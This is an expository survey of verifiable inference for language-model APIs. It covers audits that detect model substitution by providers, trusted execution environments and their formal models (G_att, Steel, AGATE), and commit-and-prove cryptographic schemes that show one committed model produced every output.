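# Formal models of trusted execution environments, and commit-and-prove schemes for showing that one model produced every output

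## Checking a computation on someone else's machine

Verifiable computation is a branch of cryptography and computer security that studies how a client can get evidence that a machine it does not control computed an answer correctly, preferably with far less work than redoing the computation. When the computation is a run of a trained AI model, researchers call this verifiable inference. The two main ways to get such evidence are trusted execution environments (TEEs) and commit-and-prove schemes. A TEE is hardware and firmware that run a program isolated from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and sign the program's output. In a commit-and-prove scheme, which needs no special hardware, the server publishes a short value that fixes one model, then attaches to every answer a proof that this model produced it.

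Suppose a company pays to use a specific language model through an API, sending prompts and receiving text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways the provider may have departed from the service it advertised. It may have used a smaller model because the servers were busy, quantized the weights by storing them at 4 bits instead of the advertised 16, skipped layers, dropped the start of a long conversation, changed the hidden prompt that precedes the client's own, or returned a stored answer to a similar question. Each of these saves money, and none can be detected from the text if the provider does it rarely. Someone other than the model's developer may also be responsible. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the examples of a routing service that swaps in another model to cut costs and an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to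 the user.

### Evidence that substitution happens

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives a statistical test of whether a commercial endpoint (one model as one provider serves it) produces the same distribution of outputs as the model's published weights. The study sampled completions of the same prompts from endpoints serving Llama models and from the weights Meta had published, then counted the positions at which each pair of completions agreed. If the two distributions are the same, a pair with one completion from each source should agree about as often as a pair from a single source. The test flags an endpoint when the difference is too large to attribute to chance. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints, at under a dollar per audit. The test can't identify the cause, because quantization, a watermark and a wrongly implemented sampling setting all change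 the distribution. However, some of the flagged endpoints differed more from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have.

A more recent measurement, from October 2026, found far fewer cases. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) recorded how often each of 94 models gives each one-word answer to requests such as "Name a bird", then attributed each endpoint's answers to the model most likely to have given them. Of 96 endpoints serving 13 open models through the routing service OpenRouter, 92 matched the model they advertised. One endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost certainly Google's Gemma 4. Its answers fitted Gemma's profile, and it gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three samples. It also billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for three test messages, which exactly matches Gemma's counts, while Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The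 provider replied that it served Meta's official release and did not address the counts. Another mismatch was consistent with the right model running with its reasoning mode off, and two remained unresolved.

Knowing a model's correct name does not tell a user how it was configured. Parikh also found that a one-line question used 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 but only 12 on GPT-4o, so somebody had added more than a thousand tokens of unseen text before the question.

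Unofficial resellers look worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three services that resell proprietary models without documenting where their access comes from, and 11 of 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint check. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 7 of 28 endpoints on six relay platforms were inconsistent with the official model, and six of those seven were labeled as Claude models. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports silent substitutions among ten commercial gateways. These results don't establish a rate for the whole market, because the samples are small and a failed check can have innocent causes.

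Those innocent causes are a serious problem for any audit that looks only at outputs. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six published audit methods on honest servers of one model, in nine configurations a provider might legitimately choose. Every method flagged the honest server as dishonest in at least one configuration, and three always did so when reasoning was off. Calibrating against all permitted configurations fixes this, but it requires the auditor to know them.

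Partial cheating is even harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, simulated a provider that answers one request in ten with a cheaper model. In the controlled trials with short replies, two earlier tests never caught it with 200 requests. The new test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but never caught it in one of the others. A provider that recognises the test questions can also send only those to the genuine model. The result of this kind of audit applies to a batch of test questions, so it is little help to a client that needs evidence about a particular reply.

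### The hardware route

An enclave is an isolated program inside a TEE, together with its memory. Intel's SGX, introduced in 2015, isolates part of an ordinary process, while AMD's SEV-SNP isolates an entire virtual machine. We use "enclave" for both. When an enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of its code and initial data, called the measurement. Changing even one byte of the program changes the measurement. An attestation is a statement, signed with a key rooted in the hardware, that binds an output to the measurement of the enclave that produced it.

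*Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes the attestation exchange in SGX. The client sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old attestation. The enclave generates a public key and puts it in a report that also carries the measurement. The quoting enclave, a special enclave on the same chip, checks the report and signs it with a private key that ordinary programs cannot reach. The client verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. It can then use the enclave's public key to set up an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.

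On AMD's chips, AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies a key specific to one chip and one firmware version. The chip derives the private half of that last key from secrets fused into it at the factory, and signs the report with it. The report covers the enclave's own public key, and the enclave can use the matching private key to sign the answer $y$. A client that has AMD's root public key and the expected measurement can therefore check the signatures from the root key down to a single reply. The chain covers the weights only if they are part of the measured data, or if the measured program contains their hash and loads only weights that match it.

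*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) sets out what the client must still assume. AMD must have built the chip honestly, kept its root keys safe and shipped firmware without exploitable holes. Whoever houses the machine must not attack it physically, for example by tapping the memory bus. In a cloud, the client therefore usually has to trust a company with the hardware while the design treats that company's system software as hostile. The program must also be sound, because an enclave with a backdoor still gets a valid attestation. Researchers have already extracted the root attestation secret from first-generation SEV-SNP chips, which let them forge reports.

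### The cryptographic route

A commitment is a short public value $c = \mathrm{Com}(m; r)$ computed from a message $m$ and a random number $r$. It is binding if nobody can find two different messages that open the same $c$, and hiding if $c$ reveals nothing about $m$. Pedersen's scheme shows how one value can do both. Take a group of prime order $q$ with two generators $g$ and $h$ such that nobody knows the exponent that turns $g$ into $h$, and set

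$$\mathrm{Com}(m; r) = g^m h^r.$$

For every other message $m'$, exactly one $r'$ gives the same $c$, so $c$ alone reveals nothing about the message. But a server that found such a second pair could compute the unknown exponent as $(m - m')/(r' - r)$ modulo $q$, which is believed to be infeasible for ordinary computers in well-chosen groups. Versions for long vectors, or trees of hashes, make it possible to commit to billions of weights.

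The server then has to show that it knows what lies behind the commitment without opening it. The standard small example is Schnorr's protocol, in which a prover shows that it knows the secret exponent $w$ in a public value $X = g^w$:

1. The prover picks a random $k$ and sends $A = g^k$.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge $e$.
3. The prover sends $z = k + ew$ modulo $q$, and the verifier checks that $g^z = A X^e$.

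If we rewind a successful prover to just after step 1 and give it a different challenge $e'$, its two answers yield $w = (z - z')/(e - e')$. An algorithm can therefore extract $w$ from anyone who can answer reliably, which is what makes the protocol a proof of knowledge. The protocol is also zero-knowledge towards a verifier that picks its challenges honestly. Anyone can produce a transcript distributed exactly like a real one without knowing $w$, by choosing $z$ and $e$ first and then computing $A = g^z X^{-e}$, so seeing a transcript teaches nothing about $w$.

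Interacting with each client separately is impractical for a server with millions of them. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the verifier's turn by computing the challenge as $e = H(X, A)$, where $H$ is a cryptographic hash function. The prover cannot tailor $A$ to the challenge, because changing $A$ changes the challenge unpredictably. The proof is then a single message that anyone can check later. Security proofs usually treat $H$ as a truly random function, and they must allow for a cheater who privately tries many values of $A$ until one gives a convenient challenge. Song allows for $2^{64}$ challenge queries over the lifetime of a service and still requires the chance of a successful cheat to stay below $2^{-40}$.

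A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) does the same for almost any computation. The prover shows that it knows secret data satisfying a stated relation. The proof is short, and checking it is much faster than repeating the computation. It is called an "argument" because the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power. A zk-SNARK also hides the secret data. For a model, the prover shows that it knows weights $W$ and randomness $r$ such that $c = \mathrm{Com}(W; r)$ and running $W$ on $x$ gives $y$. This is called "commit-and-prove" because the prover first commits to the data and then proves a statement about it.

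Proving a model's output is difficult because the computation is large and must be exact. *Sable* (2026) points out that a proof establishes a relation between integers or elements of a finite field, whereas servers run models in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of additions can change the last digits. One remedy is an integer model, a version of the network defined entirely in integer arithmetic, so that each input has exactly one correct output. Earlier systems proved models of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes per inference, well short of what a commercial service would need.

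### Two ways of stating what "secure" means

Both routes need a definition of security, and the literature uses two styles. One compares the real system with an ideal functionality, an imaginary trusted party whose behaviour defines what the system should achieve. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob one secret bit $m$. The ideal functionality takes $m$ from Alice, hands it to Bob, and tells the attacker only that a message passed. In the real system, Alice and Bob share a random key bit $k$, and Alice sends $m \oplus k$, which equals $m$ if $k = 0$ and the opposite bit if $k = 1$. The proof consists of a simulator, an algorithm that must reproduce the attacker's view using only what the ideal functionality tells the attacker. Here the simulator outputs a uniformly random bit. The attacker of the real system also sees a uniformly random bit, so the two views have the same distribution and the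 scheme is secure against eavesdropping.

If the attacker can alter messages, it can flip the transmitted bit so that Bob decodes the opposite of $m$. Under the ideal functionality Bob always receives $m$, so no simulator can imitate this attack. The proof attempt therefore reveals that the protocol doesn't protect messages from alteration, which is easy to miss if we only describe it as "encrypted". Universal composability (UC) is a demanding version of this method, in which a protocol proved secure stays secure when run alongside any others. The ideal processor $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ follows the UC approach and models attestation as a service that all protocols on a machine share.

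When the weights are private, the method requires the designer to list every permitted leak. Song gives the simulator the request, the visible reply, the usage counts that the API already returns, the commitment with its updates, and a few public facts about the service. The simulator must be able to reproduce everything else from these. So the size of a proof, its arrival time and whether the server produces one at all must not depend on hidden weights or prompts.

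The other style, called an isolation model, describes the processor as a state machine and states security as properties of its possible executions, or traces. One simple property is that no step by the operating system changes an enclave's memory. Another property, noninterference, compares two traces. It holds if, whenever two runs start from states that differ only in the secret data and the attacker does the same things in both, the attacker also observes the same things in both. A program that sets a public variable to 1 if a secret number is even and to 0 otherwise violates noninterference even though it never copies the secret, because secrets 4 and 5 lead to different observations. A second program sets the public variable to 0 and then counts the secret down to zero, one step at a time. This program satisfies noninterference if the attacker sees only the public variable, but not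 if the attacker also has a clock, because the running time reveals the secret.

That last example matters for real chips because a model may omit what an attacker can observe through caches and timing, and a theorem about the model doesn't cover anything the model omits. The same caution applies to ideal functionalities, since their definitions specify what the attacker can see.

### Consistent model use

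The property that the client in the opening example wants can now have an exact form. Let $W$ stand for the weights together with everything else that determines the output, such as numerical precision, hidden prompt and sampling rule, and let $f_W(x)$ be the output on input $x$. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so $x$ must include the random seed, and the server must not be free to choose it. Otherwise it could try seeds until it liked the text. The server publishes $c = \mathrm{Com}(W; r)$ and later sends replies with evidence. Consistent model use means:

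> There is one fixed $W$, with $c = \mathrm{Com}(W; r)$, such that every pair $(x, y)$ the client accepts satisfies $y = f_W(x)$, except with negligible probability.

The definition requires one fixed $W$ that fits $c$ and every accepted pair. A weaker definition would allow a different $W$ for each pair, as long as it fits both $c$ and that pair. With Pedersen commitments, this would guarantee almost nothing, because someone with unlimited computing power can open any $c$ to any message, so a suitable $W$ exists whenever any model at all would have answered $y$. The stronger statement follows from combining two properties. Because the SNARK is a proof of knowledge, one can extract from the prover the weights $W_1$ behind one accepted reply and $W_2$ behind another. Because the commitment is binding, a prover with bounded computing power cannot find two different openings of $c$, so $W_1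 = W_2$. On the hardware route, the measurement replaces $c$, and trust in the chip and firmware replaces the extraction argument.

The definition covers whether outputs are correct, not which machine computed them or when. Song points out that, with proofs, a provider could answer first and compute a valid trace afterwards, but would gain nothing because this takes at least as much computation as honest inference.

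A server can also commit to a small, outdated or sabotaged network and correctly prove that this network produced every answer. If the commitment is hiding, the client cannot tell from $c$ which model it is, only that it is the same one each time. Showing that $c$ commits to a model somebody has evaluated requires separate evidence.

The property also does not stop a server from giving one customer a commitment to the large model and another a commitment to the cheap one, with valid proofs for both. Neither customer can detect this split view from their own replies.

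The zero-knowledge property hides the provider's weights from whoever holds the proof, but the server that computes $f_W(x)$ and proves it ordinarily reads the prompt $x$ in full. A TEE can hide the prompt from the server's operator if the client encrypts it to a key that exists only inside the enclave and the enclave's code does not pass it on.

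## An ideal secure processor: the model of Pass, Shi and Tramèr

Intel, AMD and academic groups build TEEs in very different ways, but most designs offer the same service. The host (whoever controls the machine) supplies a program and an input and gets back the output with an attestation. In *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017) call this service attested execution, define it as an ideal functionality, $G_{\mathrm{att}}$, and work out which protocols it makes possible. Their definition is now the standard starting point for UC proofs about protocols that use TEEs.

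### The functionality line by line

$G_{\mathrm{att}}$ stands for all the attested-execution processors in the world at once. It has two parameters, a signature scheme $\Sigma$ and a registry, $\mathrm{reg}$, which lists the machines that contain such a processor. The registry is static, so no machine joins or leaves. $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ then responds to four kinds of message:

1. *initialize*: It generates a key pair $(\mathrm{mpk}, \mathrm{msk})$ with $\Sigma$ and creates an empty table $T$. These are the manufacturer's public and secret keys.
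2. *getpk*, from anyone: It returns $\mathrm{mpk}$, so anyone can verify attestations.
3. *install*$(idx, prog)$, from a machine $P$ in the registry: It picks a long random identifier $eid$ for the new enclave, stores $T[eid, P] = (idx, prog, 0)$ and returns $eid$. The value $idx$ names the protocol session. An honest machine must give the session it is really in, whereas a corrupt one can give any.
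4. *resume*$(eid, inp)$, from a machine $P$ in the registry: It looks up $(idx, prog, mem)$ in $T[eid, P]$ and aborts if there is no entry. Otherwise it runs the program on the input and the stored memory, saves the new memory, and returns the output with a signature:

$$(outp, mem') = prog(inp, mem), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\mathrm{msk}}(idx, eid, prog, outp).$$

None of these messages lets the host read or overwrite $mem$, so the host learns only what the program outputs and can influence the program only through its inputs. The program can also toss coins that the host doesn't see. Since the table has one entry per enclave and machine, no other machine can resume the enclave. But the host still decides when to call *resume*, what inputs to give and whether to pass on the result.

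Real chips sign the measurement, whereas $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ signs $prog$ itself. The signed message contains nothing that identifies $P$. This models the anonymous attestation of Intel's SGX, which used group signatures to show that some genuine chip had signed without revealing which one.

### The input is not signed

The signature covers $idx$, $eid$, $prog$ and $outp$, but not $inp$. For example, suppose a program $prog_W$ contains the weights $W$ of a language model and returns $y = f_W(x)$ for a prompt $x$. A client asks whether a tenant may end a lease early. The server adds a line telling the model to recommend a particular law firm, gives the altered prompt to the enclave, and forwards the answer $y'$ with its signature. The signature is valid because $prog_W$ did output $y'$, and the client cannot tell that the model answered a different prompt.

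The program must therefore return evidence of its input. The client sends a fresh random number $n$ with the prompt, and the program returns the pair $(H(x, n), y)$, where $H$ is a cryptographic hash function. The client computes $H(x, n)$ itself and rejects the reply if the hashes differ. The server can't find another prompt with the same hash, and $n$ prevents it from replaying an old reply. Weights loaded through *resume* would also be unsigned input, so $prog$ must contain them or their hash.

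If the program picks words with its own coin tosses, the server can still rerun a prompt until it gets a favorable answer, since every run produces a valid signature. The program could keep a list of the numbers $n$ it has already answered and refuse repeats. Or it could compute its random seed from $x$ and $n$, so that rerunning a prompt gives the same answer. The second solution needs no memory between calls, which helps if the host can tamper with stored state.

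### One key for every protocol

Pass and colleagues made $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ global, so every user, application and protocol shares one $\mathrm{mpk}$. This matches a real chip, which uses the same attestation key for every application on its machine. Giving each protocol a private copy of $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ would require a fresh manufacturer key for each run of each protocol. Private copies would make UC proofs easier, because the simulator could play the manufacturer, choose $\mathrm{msk}$ and sign whatever the proof needed. With a global $G_{\mathrm{att}}$, the simulator must work without $\mathrm{msk}$.

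Because the key is shared, an attestation made in one protocol can serve as evidence outside it. Suppose a clinic with a secure processor runs a joint computation with an insurer that has none, and sends the insurer an attestation. The insurer can show the attestation to a journalist. Since the insurer couldn't have produced the signature itself, the signature proves that some honest owner of a secure processor took part, although not which one. The clinic can then no longer deny that the computation happened. Pass and colleagues call this non-deniability. It counts as a security failure in the UC framework because the ideal functionality for the same computation would have given the insurer no such evidence.

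If the insurer also owned a secure processor, the attestation would prove nothing to the journalist, because the insurer could have used its own processor to sign the same message. Several of the theorems therefore depend on who owns a processor.

### Stateful obfuscation

Obfuscating a program means turning it into a form that others can run but not understand. In stateful obfuscation, the program also keeps secret memory from one run to the next, and whoever runs it learns no more than if they had sent queries to a trusted party that ran it for them.

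Pass and colleagues give the example of a hospital that stores a sensitive database on a cloud server. Analysts may ask for statistics, and the program adds random noise to its answers to protect individual patients. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, an analyst can reduce that to about 3.2 by asking the same question ten times and averaging the answers. Averaging ten thousand answers reduces it to 0.1, which reveals a patient count almost exactly. The program must therefore keep a privacy budget and stop answering once the budget is used up.

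Software alone can't enforce this budget, because the server can copy the hospital's program, however well obfuscated, and start each copy with a full budget. Hardware tokens without memory can't enforce it either, because they can't record past queries. Pass and colleagues prove that stateful obfuscation is impossible even with such tokens, or with an idealized form of ordinary obfuscation. It becomes possible with $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ and a secure key exchange. The hospital sends its program through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave, and the enclave tracks the budget in $mem$.

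### Why one processor is not enough

In secure two-party computation, two parties evaluate a function of their private inputs and learn nothing beyond the output. Pass and colleagues prove that general UC-secure two-party computation is impossible if one party lacks a secure processor, unless the parties have some additional trusted setup. They say the result initially surprised them. It holds even though an enclave seems to make the task easy, since both parties could send it their encrypted inputs.

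The proof considers commitments, a special case of two-party computation. Let the committer have no processor and the receiver have one.

1. UC security requires a simulator that works when the committer is corrupt. As soon as this committer sends a commitment to a value $v$, the simulator must work out $v$ and pass it to the ideal functionality. This step is called extraction.
2. The simulator sees the committer's messages and has the same access to $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ as the committer. The committer is not in the registry, so the simulator can't install or resume enclaves.
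3. The real receiver sees the same messages and can also use its own processor. It can therefore run any procedure the simulator uses, and it too obtains $v$.
4. A commitment that the receiver can read is not hiding, so no such protocol exists.

A common reference string avoids the problem. This is a public random string that a trusted party generates for each protocol run. The simulator can generate the string itself and keep a trapdoor that the real receiver lacks. A private copy of $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ would give the simulator a similar advantage, but the global version does not.

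The argument also fails if the committer has a processor. The protocol can then require the committer to give $v$ to its own enclave, and the simulator can read $v$ because it sees everything the corrupt committer sends. The real receiver never sees the messages between the committer and its own processor.

A typical AI service is in the bad case, because the provider has a secure processor and the client doesn't. However, the concrete attack behind the theorem is on deniability, and the theorem does not mean that the provider can read a prompt sent to a sound enclave. Many clients don't want deniability anyway. For example, a client who complains about a model's answer would be glad to have evidence that convinces others.

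### The two-party protocol and its trapdoor

When both parties have processors, Pass and colleagues give a protocol that is UC-secure for any function $f$. Two companies could use it to find out which has made the higher bid without revealing the bids. Each company installs the same program, apart from a bit that says which party it serves, and the protocol runs as follows:

1. Each enclave picks a secret exponent and outputs a public value, $g^x$ for one and $g^y$ for the other. The companies exchange these values with their attestations and check that the right program produced them.
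2. Each company gives its bid and the other side's public value to its own enclave. Both enclaves compute the shared key $g^{xy}$, and each encrypts its owner's bid under it.
3. The companies exchange the encrypted bids.
4. Each enclave decrypts the other bid, computes $f$ and gives the result to its owner. It refuses any ciphertext it has seen before, so a company can't send its rival's encrypted bid back as its own.

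The number of cryptographic operations doesn't depend on how complicated $f$ is, because the enclave computes $f$ as an ordinary program.

The program also has a deliberate trapdoor. The call that computes the result takes a second argument $v$. Honest parties leave $v$ empty, so the enclave returns the true result. If $v$ is not empty, the enclave outputs $v$ and signs it as though it were the result.

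This trapdoor exists only for the proof. Suppose the honest company bids 70 and the corrupt one bids 55. The simulator doesn't know the honest bid, so it runs the honest company's enclave with a dummy bid of 0. It reads the 55 as the corrupt company sends it to its own enclave, passes it to the ideal functionality and learns that the honest company won. But the corrupt company's enclave has received an encryption of 0 and would output its owner as the winner. The simulator can't forge a signature on the correct result, so it passes that result as $v$ and lets the enclave sign it. This is called equivocation, which means making an earlier message fit a result learned later. It works because the signature doesn't cover the input, so nobody can tell whether $v$ was empty.

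The trapdoor does no harm in real use, because each company takes the result from its own enclave, and a company that fills in $v$ deceives only itself. But a signed result is not evidence for anyone else, since the company could have set it through $v$. A model-serving program could not include this trapdoor, because it would let the provider get a valid signature on any answer.

The proof also requires anonymous attestation. The simulator runs the honest company's enclave on the corrupt company's processor, which works only if the signature doesn't show which machine made it. AMD's chip-specific keys identify the machine. As stated, the theorem therefore doesn't apply to such chips, even if both parties have one.

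### Repairing the case of a single processor

Hospitals that want to pool data on a cloud server usually have no secure processors of their own. For this setting, Pass and colleagues add an existing form of setup, the global augmented common reference string. A trusted party publishes a master public key and keeps the matching secret key. Any party can ask it for an identity key, which is a signature on that party's name. Honest parties never do, but corrupt parties may, so the simulator can request keys on their behalf, which gives it the power it lacked.

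The server's enclave generates a public key for each hospital. Each hospital uses the key generated for it to encrypt its data and a fresh reply key. Once the hospitals have confirmed that their ciphertexts reached the same enclave, the enclave decrypts the data, computes $f$ and sends each hospital the result encrypted under its reply key. The program also has two trapdoors for anyone who presents a hospital's identity key. The first reveals the secret key that decrypts the hospital's input, which allows extraction. The second lets the user set the result that the hospital receives, which allows equivocation.

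To make the exchange deniable, the server also encrypts its attestation. It sends the ciphertext with a proof that it contains either a valid attestation or the recipient's identity key, without revealing which. A hospital that never requested its identity key can conclude that the ciphertext contains an attestation, but an outsider can't rule out that the hospital obtained the key and made up the whole exchange.

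Pass and colleagues call this a minimal setup because honest parties only use the public key. But whoever runs it must be very trustworthy, since the holder of the master secret can compute every hospital's identity key and, with the server's cooperation, use the trapdoor to decrypt the hospitals' data. Pass and colleagues suggest that the chip manufacturer could take this role, which would give more power to a company the parties already have to trust.

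### Clocks and fairness

A two-party protocol is fair if a cheater can't learn the result and then stop before the other party learns it. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties can't even toss a coin fairly in the standard setting. Secure processors without clocks don't change this. But some chips give enclaves a clock that the host can't alter, and if both parties have such a chip, they can compute any function almost fairly.

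The two enclaves exchange inputs and compute the result, but withhold it from their owners. Each is initially set to release it in round $2^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the security parameter. The enclaves then take turns sending acknowledgements, and an enclave halves its release round whenever it receives one. With $\lambda = 10$, the initial release round is 1,024. If Alice cuts the connection when her enclave has received one more acknowledgement than Bob's, she might get the result in round 128 and Bob in round 256. In general, if a cheater learns the result by round $r$, the honest party learns it by round $2r$.

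A clock on only one side is not enough to compute general functions fairly. The proof uses contract signing, in which two parties exchange signatures. If the sender of the last message can withhold it and still get the other party's signature, fairness requires that the other party also get the sender's, so the last message was unnecessary. Repeating the argument removes every message, and the parties would then have each other's signatures without having communicated, which is impossible.

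Waiting times complicate this, because each removal could multiply the honest party's wait by some factor, making it exponentially long after many removals. But a party without a trusted clock can simulate any waiting on its own computer and skip ahead. This resets the bound at every second removal, so the argument holds. If both parties have trusted clocks, neither can skip ahead and the argument fails, as it must given the halving protocol.

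One clock does make fair coin tossing possible, together with the reference string. The server's enclave tosses the coin, sends the result to the client over an encrypted channel in round 3, and shows it to the server only in round 4. If nothing arrives in round 3, the client tosses its own coin. The server can block the message, but it must decide whether to do so before it sees the result.

### What the theorems assume about the chip

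Pass and colleagues do not claim that any existing processor achieves $G_{\mathrm{att}}$. They describe proving that a chip meets a formal specification as a separate, open problem. They also leave the attacker's powers to be defined in each chip's specification, and their theorems hold only if the attacker stays within those limits.

By their account, SGX did not protect against an attacker who measures timing, watches which memory pages the enclave uses or taps the addresses on the memory bus. A cloud operator could do any of these things. Key theft is also outside the model, because $\mathrm{msk}$ never leaks from $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ and the registry has no way to revoke a compromised chip. The model therefore cannot represent the forged reports that researchers produced with secrets from first-generation SEV-SNP chips.

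### Rolling back an enclave

$G_{\mathrm{att}}$ also assumes that each call to *resume* continues from the memory the last call left. Real enclaves lose their working memory when they crash or restart, so to keep data they encrypt it and save it on the host's disk. The host can't read or alter the saved copy, but it can crash the enclave and supply an older copy, which is called a rollback. It can also run two copies of the enclave from the same saved state and send them different inputs, which is called forking.

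*Steel* (Bhatotia, Kohlweiss and colleagues, 2021) changes $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ to allow these attacks. Its weaker functionality stores a tree of memory states for each enclave instead of only the latest state. Every call adds a state below the one it started from. An honest host always continues from the latest state, but a corrupt host can choose any state in the tree. The signature still covers only the session, the enclave, the program and the output, so a verifier can't tell that a rollback has happened.

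Steel is a protocol for functional encryption, in which a key for a function $F$ lets its holder compute $F(x)$ from an encryption of $x$ but learn nothing else about $x$. An earlier system, Iron, used SGX enclaves to do this for functions without memory. Steel extends it to functions that use randomness and remember earlier inputs. An authority's enclave approves a function by outputting the function's name, and the attestation of that output serves as the function's key. The decrypting party's enclaves check this attestation before decrypting anything.

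Bhatotia and colleagues proved Steel secure with the original $G_{\mathrm{att}}$. They used a newer version of UC for shared components because the version used in the 2017 proofs had turned out to contain inconsistencies. Their program needs a trapdoor much like $v$. They had to restrict the trapdoor because the program also outputs a public key, to which another enclave encrypts the decryption key. If a host could get any value signed through the trapdoor, it might substitute its own public key and read the reply. The program therefore adds the word "computed" to every result, including those from the trapdoor, so that nobody can pass a result off as a public key.

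The proof fails if the attacker can roll back the program's state. The counterexample is a function that accepts a secret key $K$ on its first call. On its second call it takes an input $x$, returns $F_K(x)$, where $F_K$ is a pseudorandom function, and erases the key. After that it returns only an error. The attacker makes both calls, restores the state from just before the second, and calls again with $x'$. The attacker then has both $F_K(x)$ and $F_K(x')$, although the function should have returned only one of these values.

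The simulator can't reproduce this, because in the ideal system the key no longer exists after the first answer. It can't substitute a random value for $F_K(x')$ either, because the UC framework lets the attacker learn $K$ and $x'$ from elsewhere and check the value.

The same attack undermines the earlier results on $G_{\mathrm{att}}$. Stateful obfuscation fails because the cloud server can restore the hospital's query budget after every question. The two-party protocol also fails, because a corrupt bidder can return its enclave to the state just after the key exchange, enter a different bid, and have the enclave compare it with the rival's encrypted bid again. If bids are whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, ten such trials are enough to find the rival's bid.

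Programs that store little between runs are much safer from rollback and forking. Bhatotia and colleagues conclude that functional encryption without memory, as in Iron, withstands both attacks. By the same reasoning, the model-serving program that computes its seed from $x$ and $n$ is safer, because running it again from an older state gives the same answer. The version that keeps a list of answered numbers is vulnerable because the server can restore an older list. If an enclave stores a conversation, the server could likewise remove the client's last message by restoring an earlier state. Returning a hash of the entire conversation with each answer would let the client detect this.

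For Steel, Bhatotia and colleagues propose protecting only one central enclave per decrypting party. Each function's enclave would keep a counter and send its value with every request to the central enclave for the decryption key. The central enclave would refuse the request if the counter had not increased. It would itself need protection, such as a hardware counter that can only go up. These counters are slow and wear out, so other systems spread the count over several machines, which takes extra rounds of communication. Bhatotia and colleagues left a proof of the combined system to future work. They also note that real attackers might interrupt a program partway through a call, whereas their tree contains only the states between calls.

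### A modular version

Other researchers had weakened $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ in different ways, for example by letting an enclave's memory leak to the host. In *AGATE*, Martinico and Kohlweiss (2024) put these variants into one framework. Their functionality takes three additional parameters: a set of features that enclave programs may use, a set of attacks that a corrupt host may carry out, and a rule for what the attestation contains. A program that needs a feature outside the first set won't install.

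The original $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ then has an empty list of attacks. Its features include memory that persists perfectly between calls, true randomness and a unique identifier for every enclave. Not all real TEEs guarantee these features. Steel's version adds rollback and forking to the attacks, and the version used for the fairness results adds a clock to the features. Adding some features also requires adding attacks. For example, if enclaves can store data on the host's disk, the host can refuse to return it, so a realistic version must also let the host abort the program.

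The framework is meant to show how weak hardware plus extra software can match stronger hardware. Martinico and Kohlweiss work through the example of removing rollback. A wrapper around the enclave program saves a hash of the program's state in trusted storage after each call. Before the next call, it compares the saved hash with a hash of the current state and stops if they differ. The host can still restore an old state, but this now only shuts the enclave down. In the proof, the simulator turns every rollback into an abort.

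The example assumes storage that the host can block but not falsify, which is much of what rollback protection should provide. Martinico and Kohlweiss acknowledge that this may look circular, but note that only a short hash needs the trusted storage. They state their general claims about adding features and removing attacks as conjectures, because the proofs depend on the specific features and attacks involved. The published version of *AGATE* (2025) still says it is unclear whether any real TEE can provide the security of the original $G_{\mathrm{att}}$.

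### Attestations that outsiders can check

A user who wants to complain to a regulator about a model's answer needs evidence that the regulator can verify without having taken part in the exchange. This property is called public verifiability, and some commercial enclaves offer it. Bayreuther, Berger and colleagues (2026) prove in *More from Less* that the 2017 model can't support a meaningful version of it, even though anyone can get $\mathrm{mpk}$ and check a signature from $G_{\mathrm{att}}$. The trapdoor in the two-party protocol illustrates the problem, because an outsider has no reason to trust a signature if the party presenting it could have chosen the result.

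Bayreuther and colleagues replace $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ with a new version that coordinates equivocation directly with the ideal functionality for the task, under rules that prevent abuse. The simulator no longer makes the enclave sign a result of its choice. Outside verifiers can then rely on a result even if every party to the protocol is corrupt.

They also remove the requirement that every party own a processor, without using a reference string. Their model includes designated-verifier attestations, each valid for only one party in one run of a protocol. The recipient can't use such an attestation to convince anyone else, so the non-deniability problem doesn't arise and a single enclave is enough. They compare this to what existing enclaves can do. A provider could use a designated-verifier attestation to convince a client that a particular model had answered, but the client would need a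 publicly verifiable one to convince a regulator.

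## Enclaves that leak their secrets but still sign honestly

The ideal processor $G_{\mathrm{att}}$ hides the program's memory and the manufacturer's signing key from its host. Real chips have had trouble hiding the memory, because a host can often work out what an enclave is doing from side channels, which are indirect signals such as running time or the memory addresses a program touches. *Sealed-Glass Proofs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) therefore studies a transparent enclave, which hides only the signing key from its host. The host can watch everything the program does, but it can't change the execution or forge a signature on the output. Pass and colleagues note that engineers then need to protect only the attestation code from side channels, rather than every program that might run.

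### What the host sees

A transparent enclave accepts the same messages as $G_{\mathrm{att}}$. The only difference is that *resume* also gives the host $\rho$, the random bits that the program drew during the call:

$$(outp, mem') = prog(inp, mem; \rho), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\mathrm{msk}}(idx, eid, prog, outp), \qquad \text{return } (outp, \sigma, \rho).$$

The host can use $\rho$ to reconstruct the whole memory. It knows the program, supplied every input, and knows that the memory started out empty, so it can repeat each call on an ordinary computer and read the memory there. Martinico and Kohlweiss point out that a program without random bits is transparent even in the original model, for the same reason.

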